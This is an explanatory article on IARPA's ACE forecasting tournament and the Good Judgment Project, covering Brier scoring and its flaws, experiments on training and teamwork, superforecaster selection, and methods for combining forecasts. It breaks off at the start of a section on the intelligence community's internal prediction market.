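# IARPA's ACE forecasting tournament and the origins of superforecasting

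## What was the ACE tournament, and how was accuracy scored?

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community. It centered on a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, asked them how likely various world events were, and combined their answers into one probability per possible outcome, which they sent to an independent evaluator every day. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won by a wide margin. The word "superforecaster" comes from GJP, which gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its volunteers each season.

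IARPA wanted probabilities because intelligence forecasts were "typically qualitative", as Matheny (2010) told prospective bidders in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*. The forecasts came from single analysts or small groups, and nobody generally quantified how much the analysts disagreed. Without numbers, it is very hard to tell which analysts are accurate. If an analyst writes that a government "might" fall, the word could mean 10% or 90%, and the analyst can claim to have been right whether or not it falls.

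Tetlock had scored experts' predictions numerically before ACE. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) looks back on his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. They also had little reason to do their best, because there was no competition and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. The book therefore documented how experts usually forecast, though people often cite it as proof that experts do no better than random guessing. ACE was an attempt to find out how good forecasting could get when people were really trying.

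### The design

IARPA set out the rules in its 2010 call for bids, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*. Every team would get the same questions, about 100 a year, on politics, military affairs, economics, science and society. Most would resolve within one to twelve months, and some a little later. Teams could suggest questions, but IARPA chose them, and each needed a source that would settle the answer. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* gives examples from autumn 2011: whether certain countries would leave the euro, whether North Korea would return to arms talks, and whether Vladimir Putin and Dmitri Medvedev would swap jobs.

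Each team had to recruit its own forecasters, who promised not to join any other team, so that IARPA could tell the teams' performances apart. The drawback was that a team with better volunteers would look like a team with better methods. IARPA tried to limit this problem by asking each team for a pool of forecasters about as varied in age, training and experience as IARPA's own analysts.

IARPA allowed small, uniform payments for people's time, and suggested rewarding accuracy with certificates, medals or pins instead of money. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled that GJP paid its superforecasters the same as everyone else, and that they competed for reputation and status.

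The government recruited a separate group of forecasters and used the simple, unweighted average of their probabilities as the benchmark. A team had to beat the benchmark's error score by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% (half the error) in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. These targets were demanding because earlier research had found that simple averages of many independent judgments beat both individual experts and groups of experts who talk things over. Researchers had also found it hard to beat prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events and the price serves as the forecast. IARPA ruled out both the simple average and the conventional market as entries, and warned that it would not keep funding teams that offered only minor improvements.

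IARPA's web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists five prime contractors: Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group, and the University of California, Berkeley. Press accounts tend to name universities such as MIT, Michigan and Maryland, which presumably worked under one of the contractors. Berkeley held the contract for GJP, which trained volunteers briefly, put many of them in teams, grouped the best together and combined the forecasts with a formula. George Mason's project, DAGGRE, ran a prediction market. Applied Research Associates called its system ACES, and Draper called its own SPADE.

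Tetlock and colleagues credit their rivals with some good statistical work. David Budescu and Eva Chen found a way to distinguish forecasters who contribute to a group's accuracy from those who free-ride. Others showed that averaging forecasts works best after correcting for each forecaster's over- or underconfidence.

### The Brier score

IARPA measured error with the Brier score, which it called the mean quadratic score. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance also gives a 10% chance that it won't happen. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who says 50% to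 every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 each time.

The squaring is there to make honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, but reports q. A little algebra gives the expected score:

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.42. Reporting 90% to sound decisive would raise it to 0.50. Because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, this is a *proper scoring rule*.

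Even an honest forecaster can't remove the second term, which is large for events near 50% and small for near-certainties. A raw Brier score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster, so two teams' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, as the ACE teams did. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, about the middle of the ACE field, while someone with 93% confidence and 93% accuracy scores about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

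Questions stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could revise their predictions at any time. The evaluators therefore scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores over all the days the question was open. If an event happened on the last day of a 100-day question, a forecaster who stayed at 50% for fifty days and then moved to 90% would score (0.50 + 0.02)/2 = 0.26, while one who went to 90% on the first day would score 0.02. For many questions, this is a sensible way to reward people for seeing things early.

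### A flaw in the averaging

The problem arises when the event itself closes the question. "Will this prime minister leave office by 31 December?" closes on the day the prime minister leaves, whereas a question about the price of oil on 31 December stays open until that date regardless of the price.

Every question had equal weight in a team's total score, however long it was open. Suppose a 300-day question asked whether a prime minister would resign. If the prime minister resigned on day 10, the forecasts from those ten days would make up the question's entire score. If the prime minister stayed in office, they would make up only one-thirtieth of it. An early forecast that was too low could therefore hurt a team's score badly, while one that was too high would be diluted by months of later, better forecasts. This gave teams an incentive to overstate the probability of resignation early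 on.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out how much. They use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, which is half the ACE version for yes-or-no questions. In one of their cases, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance afterwards. This could describe the fall of a government that faces a confidence vote at the midpoint and is safe if it survives. A forecaster reports a probability x during the first half and 0 from then on.

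- If the event happens, the question closes and every day that counts has the forecast x. The score is (1 − x)².
- If it doesn't, half the days have the forecast x and the other half have a correct forecast of 0. The score is x²/2.

The expected score is therefore 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4(x²/2). Honestly reporting 60% gives 0.168, while the best possible report, 75%, gives 0.15. Under an ordinary Brier score, reporting 75% would have scored worse than reporting 60%, with 0.2625 against 0.24.

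The incentive to report more than the true probability grows as the risky period gets shorter. If p is the true probability and f is the fraction of the full period in which the event could happen, the report with the best expected score is p/(p + (1 − p)f). In Sempere and Lawsen's extreme case, an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and no chance after that, so a forecaster who wants the best score should report 74%. Few real questions are this extreme, because the risk rarely ends on a known date, but many can close early on one answer and not on the other.

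The bias also depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether the prime minister will *stay* in office, forecasters can expect a better score by reporting too low a probability.

Sempere and Lawsen describe a simple fix, which is to weight each question by the fraction of its planned period that it actually ran. A question that closes a tenth of the way through then counts a tenth as much as one that runs to the end, and forecasters again do best by reporting their true beliefs. However, a forecaster who correctly predicts a sudden event gets little credit, which people find confusing.

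Even the repaired score rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters are patient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who prefer rewards now to rewards later have a similar reason to overstate the probability of early events, since these would bring earlier rewards. In both cases, one outcome is given more weight than the other, and a proper score weighted this way is no longer proper. They found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from Metaculus, a forecasting site that does not have the averaging flaw. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster who said, about a question on antitrust suits against large technology companies, that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably arrive years later, when he would no longer care. Most ACE questions resolved within a year, so impatience was probably a smaller problem there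 than the averaging.

Sempere and Lawsen asked Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of GJP, about the flaw. It replied that the problem was familiar, that Good Judgment had raised it with IARPA during ACE, and that other participants had voted against a correction. The account of the vote comes only from the company. It added that the platform its superforecasters now use has a proper scoring rule. The company also pointed to a paper by Christopher Karvetski, T. Minto and Charles Twardy, "Proper scoring of contingent stopping questions", which was unpublished in 2021 and does not seem to have been published since. Twardy had worked on George Mason's team, so at least one person outside the winning team shared the concern.

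The flaw probably didn't decide the tournament. All the teams faced the same rule, and Sempere and Lawsen reckon that even if exploiting it had made GJP's scores 10% to 20% better relative to its competitors', GJP would still have won, because the company's figures put its superforecasters at least 35% ahead of every other team. They think the true effect was small, though they call this a subjective estimate. Their more interesting worry is that a team could exploit the flaw unintentionally. A team that tunes its formula on past results, as GJP did, will end up with whatever settings scored well, including settings that scored well only because of the flaw. This affects how far to trust the practice of pushing combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

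### The result

GJP easily beat the benchmark and its rivals, but the published margins measure different things. The government's figure is in an undated case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives others, in a passage that Slate Star Codex reproduces in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*. The company's figure covers only superforecasters.

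| Who gives the figure | Whose forecasts | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government (*The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*) | GJP | Unweighted average of the benchmark group | About 70% |
| GJP's leaders (Tetlock and colleagues) | GJP's best formulas | Average of untrained people working alone | 60% |
| GJP's leaders (Tetlock and colleagues) | GJP's best formulas | Other teams | 40% |
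| Tetlock and Gardner's book (in Slate Star Codex) | GJP | Official control group | 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 |
| Tetlock and Gardner's book (in Slate Star Codex) | GJP | University-affiliated rivals | 30% to 70% |
| Good Judgment Inc. (in Sempere and Lawsen) | Median of the superforecasters | Any other research team | 35% to 72% |

On any of the benchmark figures, GJP cleared IARPA's 50% target. Tetlock dates this to the very first year.

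GJP's margins over the other teams are harder to establish. The government case study credits GJP with a bigger improvement than the other four teams combined. The 2014 figures put GJP 60% ahead of the benchmark and 40% ahead of a typical rival. If the benchmark scored 0.50, GJP would have scored 0.20 and the rival 0.33, which is a third better than the benchmark. Four such rivals would add up to an improvement of 133%, far more than GJP's, so the two accounts can't both be describing the same comparison. They may cover different seasons or different control groups: the 2014 article describes its control group as people *randomly assigned* to work alone without training, which sounds more like a condition inside GJP's own experiments than the group that the government recruited. The teams' yearly Brier scores would resolve the discrepancy, but they are hard to find. *What was the result of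 the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, a forum thread, calls such basic facts "oddly elusive".

A large margin also doesn't show that GJP's methods were better by that much. According to the government case study, four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. Mellers told Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that GJP simply recruited more people than the others did. Tetlock blamed the rivals' failure on mismanagement and said that GJP "had a way better project manager". The tournament compared whole teams, including their methods, volunteers, managers and software. Evidence about which of these factors mattered has to come from the experiments that GJP ran on its own forecasters.

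Tetlock and Gardner write that after two years GJP was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other teams. The comparison with rivals therefore covers two of the tournament's four seasons.

In April 2017, IARPA announced the release of GJP's data, including millions of individual forecasts from all four years, through Harvard's Dataverse archive (IARPA 2017). Outside researchers can use the data to rescore GJP's forecasts under a corrected rule, but they cannot recalculate GJP's margin over its rivals because the release does not include the rivals' forecasts.

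## Did training, teamwork and elite groups make people better forecasters?

GJP randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, and both made them more accurate. Members of the elite groups were more accurate still, by a wide margin, but GJP had picked them because they were already doing well, so it is harder to say how much the groups improved them.

### The experiments

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons, which covered 199 questions. GJP started year 1 with 2,246 participants and year 2 with 1,648, most of them returning. Some traded in prediction markets. The experiments on training and teamwork concern the rest, about 1,600 people in year 1 and 900 in year 2, who stated probabilities directly.

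In year 1, GJP randomly gave each of these people one of two kinds of training or none. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 who shared news and argued on a website. In year 2, GJP dropped the less effective options and limited teams to 15 people. It also put 60 of the best forecasters from year 1, who became the first superforecasters, into five elite teams of twelve.

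GJP recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who forecast at least 25 questions received $150 for year 1 or $250 for year 2, plus $100 for coming back. The experiments therefore show how training and teamwork affect educated people who like forecasting enough to do it for very little money. The effects might be smaller for employees whose boss has told them to forecast.

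### Training

Two kinds of training helped in year 1, and training in probabilistic reasoning helped more than scenario training. The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in those. It also taught them to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, to extrapolate trends in things like prices, and to watch for common errors such as overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports what they already think. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and lay them out in decision trees.

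GJP repeated the comparison every season. Among people working alone, probability training improved Brier scores by about 10% in year 1, 12% in year 2, 6% in year 3 and 7% in year 4. By year 3 the module had grown into "CHAMPS KNOW", in which CHAMPS covered probabilistic reasoning and KNOW covered politics (key players, norms and institutions, other perspectives, and wildcards). It still took no more than an hour, so it is surprising that it made any difference nine months later.

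These percentages cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions. In year 1, 152 untrained people did so, but only 119 people with probability training did. If the less committed trainees attempted too few questions to be counted, the trained group would look better than it was. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis of year 1 and also found a clear benefit, so the exclusions can't explain the whole effect.

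It is less clear which parts of the lesson worked. In year 4, GJP asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. According to AI Impacts, forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes (another name for reference classes) scored an average of 0.17, against 0.26 for the next-best principle. The political half of the module showed no benefit. However, forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and questions with an obvious set of similar past cases may simply be easier.

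### Teams

The table gives average Brier scores in year 2 for questions that stayed open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
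| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training, especially towards the end of a question, when there was more news to share. Within teams, training made little difference except in the middle weeks. One possible reason is that even "untrained" teams received some instruction in holding members to high standards of evidence and criticizing each other constructively, so the measured effect of teamwork includes the effect of that instruction. Another is that some "untrained" people in year 2 had taken scenario training the year before.

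People could choose which questions to answer, so raw averages like these partly reflect who picked easier questions. Mellers and colleagues' main analysis avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with others on the same question. Teams also did better than individuals in that analysis, and superforecasters did best.

In year 1, people who could see the crowd's forecasts did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts, and people who could talk to each other did better than both. Mellers and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the view that forecasters should work independently. But the usual argument for independence is that people working separately make different mistakes, which cancel out when someone averages their forecasts, and these scores are for individual forecasters. Working in a team could make each member more accurate but their average less accurate,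 if the members came to share the same mistakes.

In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2018), Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues studied how teams talked in years 2 and 3. In ordinary teams, one person often wrote most of the comments. Elite teams spread the conversation more widely, and their members wrote longer explanations and came back to add to them. Teams in which more people commented were also more accurate, though the benefit levelled off once about 40% of the members were commenting on a typical question. GJP didn't assign people to talk more or less, so more motivated teams may simply have talked more and forecast better.

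### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score has three parts:

score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people state and how often those events happen. Resolution measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't. Variability depends only on how common the events are, so forecasters' skill doesn't affect it.

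Suppose 20 out of 100 events happen. Ann says 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her score of 0.32 is all variability. Ben says 5% for 80 of the events, of which 4 happen, and 80% for the other 20, of which 16 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his resolution of 0.18 lowers his score to 0.14.

Superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than trained members of ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy "in large part" to resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration was good across the whole project, though everyone was somewhat overconfident. The worst errors came from people who said they were certain. They were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

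AI Impacts gives the superforecasters' calibration as 0.01 and interprets this as an average gap of one percentage point between their forecasts and how often the events happened. If the figure is a squared error, as in Mellers and colleagues' definition, the typical gap is closer to ten points, which is still good but much less impressive.

### What one surprise does to a score

On 1 September 2011, GJP's forecasters began predicting whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, and untrained individuals scored 1.31.

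The untrained individuals also thought a death was unlikely. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would score 1.44 and 1.31, so a gap of about four percentage points could explain the difference in scores. If nobody had died, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.05 and 0.07. The 15% forecast would do better on average unless such events happen more than 17% of the time, and we can't tell from a single stabbing whether they do.

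A surprise like this matters a lot over a season. The average participant answered 48 questions in year 1, so a score of 1.44 on one of them adds 0.03 to the season's average, about as much as training lowered it. Someone who had said 40%, for whatever reason, would have scored 0.72 on that question and improved considerably relative to everyone else.

### Were the superforecasters lucky?

GJP chose the top five forecasters from each of its twelve year 1 conditions for its elite teams. It based the choice on one season's performance, so luck could have helped some people get in.

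Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that this sort of selection can go badly wrong. He simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors in estimating probabilities were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

For example, suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and always scores 0.50. A worse forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random will score 0.52 on average, but the score varies and will beat the perfect forecaster's about 15% of the time. With hundreds of such people in the tournament, some will almost certainly come out ahead.

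The paradox is strongest when the best contestants are nearly perfect. When Aldous set everyone's typical error to at least 15 points, the better forecasters were the most likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. His model also assumes that people's errors are independent but, as he acknowledges, real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. His work gives a good reason to check how the people GJP picked did afterwards, but it doesn't show that GJP picked the wrong people.

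Superforecasters did well in year 2, and Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they were falling back towards the average, as people do when luck has put them on top. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports the same for a second year. AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all forecasters.

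A correlation of 0.65 is far too high to be pure luck. Some of it may be because many returning forecasters kept the same training and way of working, but that is unlikely to explain most of it. But it is also low enough that superforecasters should have moved somewhat closer to the average. People who are two standard deviations better than average one year should be only about 1.3 better the next. If the superforecasters didn't fall back, the most likely explanation is that something about being a superforecaster offset the expected decline.

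### What did the elite teams add?

Horowitz and colleagues estimated the effect of being invited to an elite team by comparing people who had just made the cutoff with people who had just missed it. The two groups had almost the same scores in year 1, so chance largely decided who was invited. In year 2, the invited forecasters were more accurate by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. Training improved the accuracy of people working alone that year by about 0.15 on a similar scale. The invited group included people who declined, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

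This is the best evidence that the elite teams improved people's forecasting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of working with other top forecasters. Everyone in an elite team also got training and teammates, while some people who had just missed out worked alone, so part of the 0.265 may come from training and teamwork in general. The analysis also leaves out anyone who answered fewer than 30 questions in year 2, and being invited to an elite team may have affected who kept going.

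Effort may also explain part of the superforecasters' advantage. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. Frequent updating is a big advantage under ACE's daily scoring, but it can't fully explain their lead, because they were already well ahead in the first week of a question (0.25 against 0.40 for trained teams). That early lead could also reflect effort, since they may have done more research before their first forecast. Nobody randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work as hard as superforecasters, so we can't tell from GJP's data how many of them would have caught up.

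The 2015 paper on superforecasters concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". That seems right, though nobody knows the proportions.

### Who forecasts well?

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts in the first two years. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. According to AI Impacts, these variables, together with training and teamwork, had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between people.

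AI Impacts ranks the things associated with good forecasting by importance and strength of evidence. It puts past performance first, followed by the number of forecasts per question, time spent deliberating, and teamwork, all ahead of intelligence and expertise. An organization that wants good forecasters should therefore probably let people forecast for a while and score the results, rather than rely on an entrance test.

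The evidence on open-mindedness is mixed. Among people working alone in GJP's training experiments, intelligence predicted accuracy in all four seasons, but neither open-mindedness nor grit reliably did. The samples were fairly small (182 to 348 people), so these experiments could have missed a modest effect.

### Less noise

GJP designed its training to reduce bias, and its early papers portrayed superforecasters as people who pick up subtle clues that others miss. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, reanalyzed the data in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021) and found that much of the improvement came from something other than reducing bias or picking up subtle clues.

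They divide a forecaster's performance into three components. Suppose forecasters have to give the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which is 25%.

- **Bias:** A forecaster who thinks the coins favor heads says 36%, which is too high every time.
- **Information:** A forecaster who has seen the first coin says 0% or 50%, depending on how it landed. These forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
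- **Noise:** A forecaster who has seen some unrelated coin, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 0% or 50%. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these components to forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

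| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise is the largest component in every row and almost the only one for training. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters' accuracy comes more from discipline than from unusually clever readings of the news.

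Part of this result comes from the definitions. The model counts overconfidence, which the training warned people about, as noise, whereas most psychologists would call it a bias. The result for superforecasters also partly reflects how GJP chose them, since people whose forecasts jump around at random rarely finish in the top 2%. The model doesn't capture their whole advantage either. Its three components add up to an improvement of 33%, but the average score fell by about 43%, from 0.14 to 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. When *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the same method to language models, the gap between the modeled and actual improvement was only one or two percentage points.

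About ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than the regular teams, because they put too low a probability on anything changing. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and score slightly better each of the many times such an event doesn't happen. This makes their expected score worse but may improve their chance of topping the leaderboard, so even a proper scoring rule may not get honest forecasts from people whose aim is to win.

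## How were the forecasts combined, and did the result beat intelligence analysts?

GJP combined its volunteers' forecasts into one probability with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result away from 50%. In 2013–14, its best formula scored about a third better than a prediction market for US intelligence analysts. This compared two very different systems, and nobody tested the superforecasters on their own, so the result doesn't prove that superforecasters beat analysts who can read classified information, though people often cite it as proof.

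### The formula

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the version that GJP used in year 4. It had four steps:

1. Drop old forecasts. For ordinary teams, GJP kept roughly the most recent 20% of the forecasts on each question. For elite teams it kept more than half, presumably because superforecasters updated so often that fewer of their forecasts were out of date.
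2. Weight the forecasters. In ordinary teams, the person with the best record counted about 16 times as much as someone with a middling one. People also counted for more if they updated often, spent longer on the site, or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but this mattered less.
3. Average the forecasts.
4. Extremize the average.

Each year, GJP chose the settings that would have worked best in earlier seasons.

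A simple version shows how the last two steps work. Convert each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen, take the geometric mean of the odds, and raise it to a power *a*:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% are odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Their product is 14, and its cube root is 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. With *a* = 2, the odds become 5.81 and the probability 85%. In year 4, GJP used smaller values of *a*, 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones, which would give 79% and 76%. Giving the 80% forecast four times the weight of each of the others would raise the combined forecast before extremizing from 71% to 76%.

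GJP also had a version that averaged the probabilities directly and then extremized the result. For the elite teams, the two versions scored almost the same (0.156 and 0.157). *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) had earlier tested a formula with only one number to tune on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used alternatives, and tuning only one number made it hard to overfit to past data.

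Extremizing helps only if the crowd is right often enough. Under the Brier score, moving a forecast from 71% to 85% improves the average score only if such events happen more than 78% of the time, the midpoint between the two. Extremizing worked well for GJP because its best formulas were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, according to Tetlock and colleagues. Extremizing can't change that percentage, since it never moves a forecast across 50%.

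### Why averages are too cautious

Jonathan Baron and colleagues give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster gets the odds right, another makes them five times too high, and a third makes them five times too low. Their forecasts are 95%, 99% and 79%, which average 91%. Both mistakes change the odds by a factor of five, but the low one moves the average much more. The median and the geometric mean of the odds would both still give 95%, so using either instead of the ordinary average fixes this problem.

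The other problem, which a better average doesn't fix, is that each person has only part of the information. Someone who knows they are missing a lot will sensibly stay close to 50%. But if many people lean the same way for different reasons, the group has much stronger evidence than any of its members. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that fixed-weight averages of different forecasts are underconfident.

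How much to extremize depends on how much of their information the forecasters have in common. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should think there is a 2/3 chance that it's the two-headed coin. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the coin, and both were heads, the combined forecast should be 4/5, because each head doubles the odds. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so we can't work out the right combined forecast from their individual forecasts alone.

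In the simple formula, *a* should be 1 if two people saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. If a hundred people each saw a different flip, *a* should be 100.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also model the cases in between. They imagine a pool of evidence, some for the event and some against, of which each forecaster sees a part. Suppose there are N forecasters who each see a fraction δ of the pool, any two of them share a fraction λ of what they see, and together they see a fraction δ′. The typical best amount of extremizing is then:

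N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

This factor multiplies a quantity very similar to the logarithm of the odds, so it works much like *a*. For two forecasters who each see 30% of the evidence, the factor is about 2.6 if they see completely different parts, 1.5 if they share half of what they see, and 1 if they see the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar conclude that forecasts from people who work closely together need less extremizing than forecasts from people who draw on separate sources.

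GJP's powers fit this theory. The elite teams, whose members talked to each other more, needed less extremizing than the ordinary teams. The powers are also very small for crowds of hundreds, which suggests most forecasters were relying on the same news.

Overconfidence is another reason to use a low power. Suppose three people read the same article and all say 90%, but people like them are right only 75% of the time when they say this. The best combined forecast is then 75%, which requires a power of 0.5. A power below 1 pulls the forecast towards 50%, the reverse of extremizing. Many of GJP's volunteers were overconfident, so its powers were probably a compromise between correcting for this and using information scattered among them.

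The formula also treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, which is a bad assumption for rare events. If forecasters know only that 5% of similar countries have a coup each year, they will all correctly say 5%, but a power of 1.5 would turn this into 1.2%. GJP's powers worked well on average for the kinds of questions that IARPA asked, but they might not work as well for others.

GJP also tuned its formula using a score that could reward overstating the chance of events that close a question early. But it isn't clear that this made GJP extremize too much, because extremizing lowers any forecast below 50%.

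### Polls or markets?

Prediction markets do some of this weighting without a formula, since confident traders can bet more and successful ones have more to bet with. In 2017, Atanasov and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. The market was more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from prediction polls, but less accurate than team polls whose forecasts were combined with a better formula.

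The market in that experiment was a continuous double auction, in which people can buy only when someone else is willing to sell, so it works poorly when few people are trading. In year 3, GJP randomly assigned forecasters to either an auction like this or a market with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and raises it as people buy. At GJP's settings, buying 100 "yes" shares on a new yes-or-no question moved the price from $50 to about $60. The automated market did better over 147 questions, scoring 0.211 compared with the auction's 0.245 (lower is better). The auction did especially badly on questions with few traders.

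In year 4, Atanasov and colleagues compared polls with automated markets, using separate crowds of ordinary and elite forecasters. The table shows average Brier scores for the combined forecasts on 136 questions.

| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Automated market | 0.215 | 0.173 |

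The elite crowds won easily under both systems, though each had fewer than 140 people and each ordinary crowd had more than 400. A simple average of the elite forecasts even beat the full formula applied to the ordinary ones. When Atanasov and colleagues used only two of the ten elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, the simple average of their forecasts still scored about 0.176.

The choice between polls and markets mattered much less. Polls did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the elite crowds, forecasters also weren't randomly assigned, because returning superforecasters chose which system to join, and 85 out of 107 chose polls. Much of the elite market's disadvantage came from prices too close to 50%. Extremizing them with a power of 1.32 improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best power in hindsight, 1.75, only improved it to 0.158, so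 the exact power isn't very important.

The elite polls' advantage over the ordinary polls came entirely from resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Both kinds of poll had very small calibration errors (0.009 and 0.008). This makes sense because extremizing can correct a crowd that is too cautious, but it can't improve the crowd's resolution.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts by 30%?

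From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence community ran its own prediction market on a classified network. About 4,300 users, trading points instead of money, made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

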